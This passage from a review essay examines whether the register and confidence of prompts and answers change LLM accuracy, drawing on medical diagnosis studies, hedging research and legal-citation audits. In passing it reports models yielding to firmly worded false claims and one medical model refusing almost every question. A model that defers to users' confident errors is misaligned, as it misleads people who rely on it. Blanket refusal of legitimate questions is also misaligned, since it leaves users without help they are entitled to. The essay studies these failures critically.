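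Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, which doesn't mean that such conclusions were nearly five times as common. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, 68% of the models' summaries would have.

The broader claims often included hedges such as "suggests" or "may". One abstract reported that aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin in patients who had hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis. Llama's summary began "the study suggests" but concluded that enoxaparin "is more effective" after hip or knee replacement, without limiting the claim to patients with osteoarthritis. A hedge expresses doubt about a claim but does not specify where it applies, so an answer can sound cautious and still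 claim too much.

The counts include some trivial changes. In one example, DeepSeek kept the patient group and the comparison but changed "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would find misleading. The experiment also had no plain-language condition, so we can't conclude from it that academic prose causes overgeneralisation. But it does show that a summary can use academic wording and hedges and still lose the qualifications.

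### Expressions of certainty in the prompt

Confidence is another part of tone that a prompt can set. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) followed trivia questions with the start of an answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and let the model complete it. They tried 50 phrases like "I think it's". GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after phrases that expressed uncertainty and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty.

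Still, hedging didn't generally make GPT-3 more accurate than it was with no added phrase. On TriviaQA, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with the ordinary prompt. A few phrases did beat the ordinary prompt, including "Online says it's", at 66%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a common set of training data. On the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, the phrases "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those giving help often softened their advice out of politeness. A model that imitated these patterns could associate certainty with someone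 who doesn't know the answer. The truthful-persona hypothesis proposes this kind of inference from style, although here the confident style points to the less reliable writer.

The effect was smaller in GPT-4, a stronger model, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after expressions of certainty. That gap is 2.9 points, compared with 7.6 for GPT-3. These results may not carry over to current chatbots, which usually reply to a message instead of completing the user's sentence.

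Later tests have studied confidence in the user's message. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 17 models about false or controversial claims, either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or firmly ("I firmly believe that..."). Firm wording reduced the models' success in rejecting the claims by up to 15%, and 10 of the 17 were significantly affected. The likely cause is that models tend to agree with the user, which differs from the pattern Zhou and colleagues found in training text. In both experiments, though, a more confident prompt made a wrong answer more likely.

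Other aspects of a prompt's tone have less consistent effects. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that tone changed the accuracy of four recent models, but not in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral wording, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate wording.

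## Does the register of the question change the accuracy of the answer?

Users' questions also vary in register. A patient might type "my chest feels heavy when I climb stairs", while a doctor would write "exertional chest pressure". Several research teams have given models the same medical case in different registers and compared the answers with a known diagnosis. These experiments come closest to register-matched tests of accuracy, because the right answer stays the same whatever the wording. But they vary the register of the question rather than the answer, and nearly all are about medicine.

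Two of the most detailed experiments disagree. In one, models made about a quarter more errors when patients told the story, but in the other, register made almost no difference.

### Exam cases in patients' words

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a dataset of medical exam questions, and had a Gemini model retell each one as a clinician, as a patient under financial strain, and as a patient who described illness through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automatic check compared every retelling with the original facts, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found no missing or altered facts. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions.

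Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the patient under financial strain and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphor. All twelve models did worse on both patient voices than on the clinical one, making 26% more errors on average.

One case described a patient with frontotemporal dementia who had no hallucinations. In the metaphorical version, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". With the clinical wording, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. With the metaphorical wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations. The models seem to have responded to the mention of phantoms and missed the negation.

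The retellings differed in more than register. The clinical ones averaged 117 words, while the two patients' versions averaged 261 and 301. The patients spoke in the first person, often left out their exact age, and usually added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues therefore looked at questions where these differences were smaller. The gap was 9.4 points for the shorter retellings and 9.8 for the longer ones, so length doesn't explain the gap. On the 106 questions where both patients gave their age and added at most one relevant detail, it was 6.5 points.

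In 84 of the financial-strain retellings, the Gemini model copied the whole original case after the patient's story. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than on the clinical versions. Missing facts can't explain that drop, but adding an irrelevant story might, regardless of its register.

The researchers also generated the clinical retellings at a lower temperature (0.25) than the patients' (0.90). Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The effect of this difference remains untested, so they don't claim that register alone caused the loss. Generating long clinical retellings at the higher temperature would help settle the question.

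### Rewriting the patient's account first

Singh and colleagues also tried to close the gap. The table shows average accuracy for the 11 models that could follow all the instructions.

| Method | Clinical voice (%) | Patient voices (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
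| Both of these instructions | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Fill in a structured form, then answer | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Telling a model to ignore the patient's manner did little to narrow the gap, but having the same model rewrite the account as a clinical case halved it and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points.

The benefit of rewriting may come mostly from removing the patient's story rather than from the professional register. Besides changing the register, the rewriting step removed money worries, emotions and metaphors, and the model then answered the exam's original question sentence, which many patients' versions had reworded. The structured form narrowed the gap just as much without any clinical prose. It lowered accuracy overall because it lost more of the facts.

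Rewriting also introduced errors. In 34% of the rewritten patient accounts, the model added a numerical age that the patient had not given, typically off by about 8 years. In 19% to 29%, depending on the voice, it invented a vital sign, test result or dose. A doctor using this method would need to keep the patient's own words in view.

### Real cases and frontier models

In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. Xia used 400 real outpatient and emergency cases from a Shanghai hospital. Each case had six versions: neutral record prose, very polite, low education, highly anxious, dialect, and high health literacy, which used precise terms and measurements. Xia first listed the facts every version had to keep, such as when the illness began and which symptoms were absent, and rejected any version that departed from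 them.

Eight models diagnosed every version in Chinese and English, three times each, for a total of 115,200 calls. Three models often gave a different diagnosis when they repeated a case, so Xia left them out of the main analysis. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy of the other five across the six registers.

| Model | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1 | 98.0–98.9 |
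| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2 | 98.4–99.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8 | 97.2–97.7 |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8 | 93.9–95.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0 | 92.2–94.3 |

No model varied by as much as 3 points, and accuracy did not fall steadily as the wording moved away from record prose.

Xia also tested for equivalence, with margins fixed in advance at 3 percentage points for accuracy and 0.05 for the similarity between answers. To calculate similarity, Xia divided the number of words that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For example, "Likely angina, arrange urgent ECG" and "Probable angina, arrange urgent ECG" share four of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67. For Chinese, Xia used pairs of adjacent characters instead of words.

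Models word their answers differently even when given the same input twice. Xia therefore measured a noise baseline, the similarity between repeated answers to the same version of a case. It averaged 0.640 for the five models in Chinese. If register had no effect, a model's answers to the neutral and anxious versions should be about as similar as two of its answers to the neutral version.

Average similarity was lower than the baseline by 0.004 for high health literacy and by 0.016 for anxiety, with the other registers in between. All five 95% confidence intervals lay within the 0.05 equivalence margin. The intervals for politeness, anxiety and dialect also lay entirely below zero, so these registers probably did change the answers slightly more than repeating the question would, but the differences were small enough to be compatible with equivalence.

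The 0.05 margin is harder to defend. Xia set it at about three times the width of the baseline's confidence interval and describes this as three times the models' own variation. But the interval's width shows how precisely Xia knows the average, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. With 100 cases instead of 400, the same rule would give a margin about twice as wide, even though the models would vary no more.

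The accuracy results are also less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The largest difference from neutral prose was 2.67 points, which is inside the equivalence margin. But five combinations of model and register, all involving Qwen4-Max or GPT-6.2 Sol, failed the equivalence test because their confidence intervals extended past the margin by up to 1.83 points. The three strongest models passed, and Xia's 95% intervals make the test stricter than the usual 90% intervals would.

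Even a pass means less when accuracy is close to 100%, because a model with a 2% error rate could more than double its errors and still stay within 3 points. GPT-6.2 Astra got only about 4 to 8 of the 400 Chinese cases wrong, depending on the register. The 26% increase in errors that Singh and colleagues found would raise a 2% error rate only to about 2.5%, a change too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

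The cases were also fairly easy. They covered 35 common conditions with typical symptoms, and the prompt named the hospital department, which rules out many diagnoses. Xia limits the conclusion to typical cases of common illnesses where the model gets all the information at once.

### An apparent loss of information

Xia also showed how a poor measure can produce a false result from the same data. Researchers often check whether a model has kept the important facts by searching its answer for keywords. With this method, the five models appeared to keep 37.1% of the listed facts when the input was neutral prose and 30.3% when it was in the low-education register. The difference, 6.85 points before rounding, was highly significant. The table breaks the difference down by type of fact.

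| Type of fact | Neutral (%) | Low education (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptom | 40.4 | 10.7 |
| Associated symptoms | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| Trigger | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Absent symptoms | 30.1 | 25.8 |
| Time of onset | 23.1 | 18.0 |

The list of facts used standard medical terms, such as "retrosternal crushing pain". When the patient's version said "a heavy pressure in the chest", the models tended to repeat that phrase, so the keyword search counted the symptom as lost even though the answer mentioned it. The high-literacy versions support this explanation. They were also rewritten and were about 41% longer than the neutral versions, but they used medical terms, and their score differed from the neutral score by only 0.05 points. A larger experiment would repeat this kind of error and make the false result more statistically significant.

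Xia attributes the loss almost entirely to the main symptom, but that category accounts for only about three quarters of the average decline across the five types. Reworded times, such as "a fortnight" for "two weeks", or missing information might explain some of the rest.

Xia recommends comparing meanings instead of words, but the paper's own "semantic similarity" is the word-overlap score described above, so it has much the same weakness. "Heavy pressure in the chest" and "retrosternal crushing pain" have no words in common and would score 0. The English version also ignores words of fewer than three letters, so "no heart attack" and "heart attack" would score a perfect 1. The accuracy scores depend on matching words too. In English, for example, a diagnosis counted as correct if it shared at least 60% of its words with the reference.

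A direct comparison of the diagnoses is better evidence. Xia compared Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to the neutral and low-education versions of all 400 cases. The wording of the main diagnosis differed in 22 of them (5.5%), and only in details such as whether stable angina involved a single blood vessel. When the same model answered the same version three times, its diagnoses differed in 8% of cases. At least for this model, changing the register seems to have affected the diagnosis no more than repeating the question did.

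### Technical and plain questions

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked, using technical terms in some questions and plain ones in others. They asked each question twice and had another model judge whether the two answers reached the same conclusion. The answers agreed 76.1% of the time for technical questions and 75.5% for plain ones.

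They also paired positive questions ("Does X work for Y?") with negative ones ("Does X not work for Y?"). Agreement then fell to 71.5% for technical questions and 71.9% for plain ones, so adding "not" affected agreement more than the vocabulary did. Across both kinds of pair, agreement did not differ significantly between technical and plain questions (p = 0.858). If the answers were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 1 point either side of zero, so any real effect on agreement is probably small.

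But two answers can agree and both be wrong, so agreement rates don't measure accuracy. The researchers also compared answers to technical questions only with each other, and did the same for plain questions. If a model had always concluded that a treatment worked when the question was technical, and that it didn't when the question was plain, both agreement rates would have been 100%. The experiment therefore shows that models are about equally consistent in both registers, but not that they give the same answer in both.

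Some plain questions were also less specific. One technical question was about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for uterine carcinosarcoma. The plain version was about "treatment after surgery" for womb cancer, which covers more treatments and more diseases. The trial summaries probably limited the harm by showing the model which treatment and disease were meant. A system that had to search for its own evidence might find different trials for the two questions.

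### Hedges, exclamations and typing errors

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to patients' messages. They used a model to add uncertain language to one version and "colourful" language, such as exclamations and intensifying adverbs, to another. Other versions changed the patient's gender or introduced typing errors, extra spaces or unusual capitals. Four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, then recommended whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive further resources such as a test.

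Colourful language shifted advice about managing at home the most, by about 13%, followed by uncertain language at about 10%. Typing errors shifted it by 7% and extra spaces by 6%, although neither has any meaning, so about half of the effect of colourful language may be general instability in these models rather than a response to style. Errors that left patients with too little care also rose by 5.9 points with colourful language.

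Adding a hedge or an intensifier can also change the facts a patient reports. "Maybe I had a fever" is weaker evidence than "I had a fever", and "very painful" is worse than "painful", so a good doctor might reasonably respond to either change. The same group gave similar versions to 36 medical students and reported that the students' decisions were more stable than the models' when the patient's style changed (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *The MedPerturb Dataset*).

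Mutual information, the measure used in the comparison, makes the models look less stable than they were. It measures how well a decision on one version of a case predicts the decision on the other, and it is always low for a person or model that gives nearly every case the same answer. The models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it in 2 of 100 cases, and always gives both versions the same answer, scores 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in half the cases and changes 20% of the answers between versions scores 0.28 bits. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people are less sensitive to style than models.

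Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports that clinical accuracy fell by roughly 7% when the researchers altered messages in simulated conversations. That figure comes from changes to gender, typing and punctuation. The researchers left the uncertain and colourful versions out of this test because clinicians had written the original cases, so the result is only weak evidence about register.

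### When the model has to ask

In a conversation, how a patient speaks can affect which facts the model receives. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records and had a language model play the patient, varying the patient's education, fluency and emotion while keeping the record the same. Fifteen models, including the one that played the patient, each played the doctor. Diagnostic accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated. Less fluent language also lowered accuracy, and emotion had a modest effect that varied by model.

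The move to conversation mattered far more. GPT-4o diagnosed 67.5% of cases correctly when it received the full record, but only 31.6% when it had to question the patient. Accuracy fell by between 13 and 39 percentage points across the fifteen models. Their questions brought out only 10% to 37% of the information in the record, and accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians using the same interface were right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for five of the models, and needed fewer questions.

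In one case of heart failure, a patient with little education talked about eating too much salt, and the model's final diagnosis was a vague digestive problem. A better-educated version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling first, which prompted a question about breathlessness when lying down, a typical sign of heart failure. Both patients had the same record, but they gave the model different facts. The 7-to-8-point difference therefore measures the combined effect of wording and information.

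Other research on conversation suggests a similar distinction between what patients reveal and how they sound. Xia describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, which found that a patient's communication style changed the clinical advice a conversational system gave. Xia notes that this style could change what the system asked next, and that the study did not separate changes in diagnosis from changes in wording. In *DischargeSim* (2025), which simulates conversations with patients leaving hospital, models were more supportive towards anxious patients, but the factual quality of their replies stayed fairly stable.

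Simulated patients may still be easier to talk to than real ones. Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 1,298 participants in which models alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in less than 34.5%.

### Why the results differ

Model strength is the most obvious explanation for the conflict between the two main experiments, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Xia's frontier models were right more than 90% of the time, while the open models in Singh and colleagues' experiment averaged 63.5% even on the clinical voice. Yet two of the small models that Xia left out of the main analysis also varied little across the six registers. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy varied by only 2.4 points (63.2% to 65.6%), and that of MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model, varied by 3.4 points. An earlier MedGemma of the same size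 had the second-largest loss in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Xia's small models gave inconsistent answers to individual cases, but a loss of 10 points should still have been visible in averages over 400 cases. Among the models that Singh and colleagues tested, size also had no detectable relationship with the loss.

The cases also differed, which probably matters at least as much. Xia changed the wording of a short history and kept its facts fixed. Singh and colleagues surrounded the facts with a personal story, and their exam questions included wrong answers designed to be tempting. Length alone is unlikely to explain the different results, since Xia's polite English versions were nearly twice as long as the neutral ones with no clear loss of accuracy. A typical description of a common illness may be hard to misread in any register.

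Singh and colleagues gave the models each case in a single message and still found a loss of accuracy, so register can have an effect without a conversation. This contradicts Xia's suggestion that earlier findings of the effect may apply only to conversations. A conversation does add a second way for register to cause errors, because the important fact may never come up if the model responds with the wrong question.

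These results give people little reason to use medical language when they describe a common problem clearly and completely to a current frontier model. Saying when the symptoms started, which symptoms are absent and what medicines they take is probably more useful. The evidence is weaker for unusual illnesses and vague descriptions. Testing frontier models on Singh and colleagues' retellings would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from weaker models and how much from harder material.

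### False claims in clinical notes

Professional wording in the input can also do harm if it leads a model to accept a false statement. A different study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested 20 models on medical misinformation. The models accepted false claims about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with basic prompts, they accepted 46.1% of false claims in hospital discharge notes and 8.9% of those in Reddit posts.

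Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its truth does. The comparison between notes and posts can't establish that, because they contained different false claims. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers inserted one invented recommendation into each real discharge note but collected common health myths from Reddit. One invented recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. That is less familiar than a popular myth, and it appeared among true statements about a real patient. A model might reject more of the myths because its training data contained corrections of them.

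The study also made a closer comparison by varying how the prompt presented a claim. Models accepted false claims more often when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the prompt said that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 points on average. But these prompts varied who endorsed the claim, and an endorsement can be written in any register. The earlier experiment by Bian and colleagues, which presented false statements as tweets or research papers, is closer to a test of register. An even better test would put the same false recommendation in a discharge note and a Reddit post of equal length.

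GPT-4o accepted false claims 10.6% of the time, while some small models, including Gemma 3 4B, accepted them more than 60% of the time. Larger models tended to do better, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, but there were exceptions. Extra medical training didn't reliably help, and one medical model accepted no false claims only because it refused to answer almost everything. Professional notes therefore still need checking, particularly when a small model summarises them.

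### Questions outside medicine

Evidence from other subjects is less direct. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions from 13 general datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and academic exams. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and classed the question as safe, borderline or risky by how many answers were wrong. They then looked for features of the original question that were associated with higher risk.

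Vagueness had the strongest association with errors. Questions that lacked specific detail had 2.4 times the odds of being in a riskier class. Specialised subject matter made no difference overall, with an odds ratio of 1.003, and rare words raised the odds by only 10%. Neither result suggests that technical vocabulary makes GPT-4o much more or less accurate.

Complex clauses were associated with 76% higher odds of a wrong answer from GPT-4o, which might matter for legal questions, since legal prose often embeds one clause inside another. However, questions with more clauses overall had a lower risk. The analysis is also correlational, and difficult questions may need more complicated sentences, so it doesn't show whether rewording the questions would help.

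A matched test in law would be harder to build than one in medicine, because legal terms often have meanings that everyday words lack. In contract law, for example, "consideration" is whatever each side gives in return for the other's promise. Replacing it with "payment" would make a question plainer but could change its correct answer.

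## Do wrong answers sound less professional than right ones?

A reader who can't check an answer may have little but its style to judge it by. If models hedged more or used fewer technical terms when guessing, style would be a useful warning even if it didn't affect accuracy. The most direct evidence shows mostly small differences in hedging, length and readability between right and wrong answers. Audits of legal and academic writing have also found many false statements in polished professional prose.

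### Hedging as a warning sign

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (ones anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that left out its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers marked each answer right or wrong and noted unprompted hedges such as "I think" and "might".

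The models attempted 1,169 answers and otherwise mostly asked for the missing information. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Without a hedge | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would catch 128 errors and miss 390. Discarding every hedged answer would reduce the error rate only from 44.3% to 40.2%.

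Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for hedging as a sign of error. When one wrong answer is paired with one right answer, only the wrong one has a hedge in 22% of pairs, and only the right one does in 8%. In the remaining 70% or so, both answers have a hedge or neither does, so a reader relying on hedges has to guess. If half of those guesses are correct, the reader identifies the wrong answer in about 57% of pairs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57. The published figure is slightly lower because it also separates assertive answers, such as those with "definitely", from plain statements.

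In a stronger model, hedged answers could be wrong more often than unhedged ones and still usually be right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and hedges on the same shares of its wrong and right answers as these models did. Its hedged answers would be wrong 10.5% of the time and its unhedged ones 4.3%.

Hedging was especially unhelpful when the question was incomplete. A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to guess which chief the user means. Answers to incomplete questions were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. But 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions had a hedge, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

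The coding rules limit what this shows about professional prose. The researchers put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, although academic and medical writers use such words constantly. A more sensitive measure might find a stronger signal. The two raters also agreed only moderately about hedging (kappa 0.498) until they reread the definitions and scored it again, when they agreed perfectly. Gemma 4 31B hedged on 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super on 18%, so an unhedged answer is less reassuring from some models than from others.

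Other work also finds that hedges are unreliable. Liu and Cohan's experiment, described earlier, found that a model's choice of hedge reveals little about its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research and reaches a similar conclusion about hedges in general.

Training may partly explain this. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made hedges a more reliable guide to confidence. Developers can also use a measure of the model's uncertainty to place hedges, instead of leaving the wording to the model. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a system that did this hedged 29 conversational turns that were wrong and 13 that were right, so 69% of its hedges were justified. The figure was 64% in Sadi and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't directly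 comparable, because even randomly placed hedges will land on wrong answers more often in a task that produces more errors.

### Length, readability and other visible features

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for a broader set of clues. They tested the language model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They took 3,019 of its answers to factual questions, all with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They then measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific details and the stated confidence.

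No single feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones well. The largest difference was in stated confidence, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.53. A classifier that combined all 15 features reached 0.548, and a more flexible one reached 0.566.

Pandey and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They judged that a filter would need an AUROC of at least 0.60 to be even marginally useful, and both classifiers were significantly below that. There is probably a signal, though one too weak to be useful, because the first classifier's 95% confidence interval (0.525 to 0.571) excludes 0.5. Their description of the result as indistinguishable from chance is therefore slightly too strong.

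The result doesn't hold for every model. The same kind of classifier scored 0.542 for Gemma, 0.591 for Llama and 0.641 for Ministral, all of similar size. Ministral's score is above the researchers' own threshold, so its wrong answers did look somewhat different from its right ones. (The paper's claim that errors in Apple's model are harder to spot than any rival's also conflicts with Gemma's lower score.)

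Answer length helped identify wrong answers to school mathematics problems (AUROC 0.680), probably because harder problems need longer working, but it was barely better than chance on trivia (0.513). A long solution to a mathematics problem is therefore a mild warning sign.

Agreement between repeated answers was a much better clue to accuracy than the style of any one answer. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question and checked whether they agreed, the AUROC was 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematics. A system that declined to answer when the samples disagreed raised the accuracy of its remaining answers from 43% to 83%, though it answered fewer questions. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

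Neither experiment measured professional register directly. The closest measure was readability, which falls with long words and long sentences, but neither experiment counted jargon, nominalisations or passives. Most of the answers were also short, which makes their register hard to judge.

Measurements of jargon would also be hard to interpret. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, the models got 54.5% of the "specialist" questions wrong, compared with 28.6% of the general ones, after the researchers dropped 14 questions that referred to missing answer options. The specialist questions were mainly about clinical knowledge and common misconceptions. If answers to clinical questions contain more technical terms, wrong answers could contain more jargon simply because those questions are harder. Researchers would therefore have to compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions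 on the same subject.

### An audit of legal research tools

Legal writers support their claims with citations, so legal answers contain what looks like evidence of their accuracy. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable that evidence is in three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool searches a legal database, then has a language model write an answer from the documents it finds. The researchers asked 202 preregistered questions and graded the answers by hand. An additional grader checked 48 of the answers and gave the same overall grade 85.4% of the time.

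In the audit, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or is "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support the claim. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. The same answer is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. If it cites nothing, it counts as incomplete, as does a refusal.

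| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

The last two columns suggest that longer answers contain more errors, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a longer answer makes more claims that could be false. But Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate is low partly because it often gave no complete answer. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, hallucinations made up 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, which gave the longest answers, and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave the shortest.

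Many of the false answers are impossible to spot without reading the cited case. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described an earlier California decision as good law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a court, a date and a real case number.

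A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools also produced "text that sounds reasonable" but cited cases that didn't support it.

The audit found one visible clue to errors, a missing citation. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, an uncited sentence in a heavily cited answer deserves particular suspicion, though the researchers didn't measure how often such sentences were wrong.

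Magesh and colleagues graded the tools' ordinary legal prose and never asked for the same answers in plain English, so their audit can't show whether the professional register caused the errors they found. They also told GPT-4, which they included for comparison, not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so the audit can't fairly test hedging, at least for that model.

The rates are also out of date. LLRX (2026), a website about legal research, notes that the audit predates two newer products, Lexis Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel.

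### Newer tests of legal citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at different times. They gave the models 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference.

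The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release (mid-2024), then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 (November 2025). These rates are per citation, so the risk for a whole document is higher. If errors were independent, a ten-citation document would have a 12% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the 1.23% rate and a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both chances somewhat lower.

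The count leaves out subtler faults. Liu and colleagues identified five kinds of false citation in real court filings and inserted examples into 500 excerpts from genuine legal briefs written before ChatGPT existed. They then had GPT-5 look for the faults with access to legal databases. Their research summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives the share of each kind that GPT-5 caught.

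| Fault | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A reference to "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100% |
| The name and reference don't match | "Boone v. Vinson" with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 97.1% |
| The page is wrong | Page 511 instead of 514 | 18.2% |
| The quotation is altered | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 82.6% |
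| The case doesn't support the claim | A real case with a different holding | 84.0% |

The result for page numbers was poor because free databases often omit them. Overall, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the false citations, but about half of its alarms were false, judging by its F1 score of 60.5%.

Changing a page number or case name to a wrong one doesn't change the style of an answer, just as naming the wrong vitamin doesn't in the scurvy example, so someone has to look up the case to find the error.

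In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right legal authority isn't available. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the court's legal conclusion) had been removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from a list or choose "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was right.

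Six general language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, most often. The models replied with only the letter of an option, so professional wording can't have caused these mistakes. A model can therefore commit to a wrong authority before it writes any legal prose.

Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. Their probability for "none of these" separated passages with a correct holding from those without one, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89. Spotting wrong answers to trivia is a different task, but this suggests that a computed probability can carry information that an answer's wording leaves out. The most cautious of these models, Jev, still picked a wrong holding in 30% of the passages without a correct one. It also rejected the correct holding in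 26% of the passages that had one, while every general model did so less than 8% of the time.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Demir compared registers. The nearest thing to a claim about register in law comes from a paper on people who represent themselves in court. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) calls it "plausible to assume" that models hallucinate more when users describe their problems in lay terms. That is a reasonable guess, since lay wording can be ambiguous, but the paper doesn't test it, and it concerns the wording of the question rather than the answer.

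### Counting court cases

The best-known legal hallucinations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief with invented quotations and citations to at least six nonexistent decisions, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

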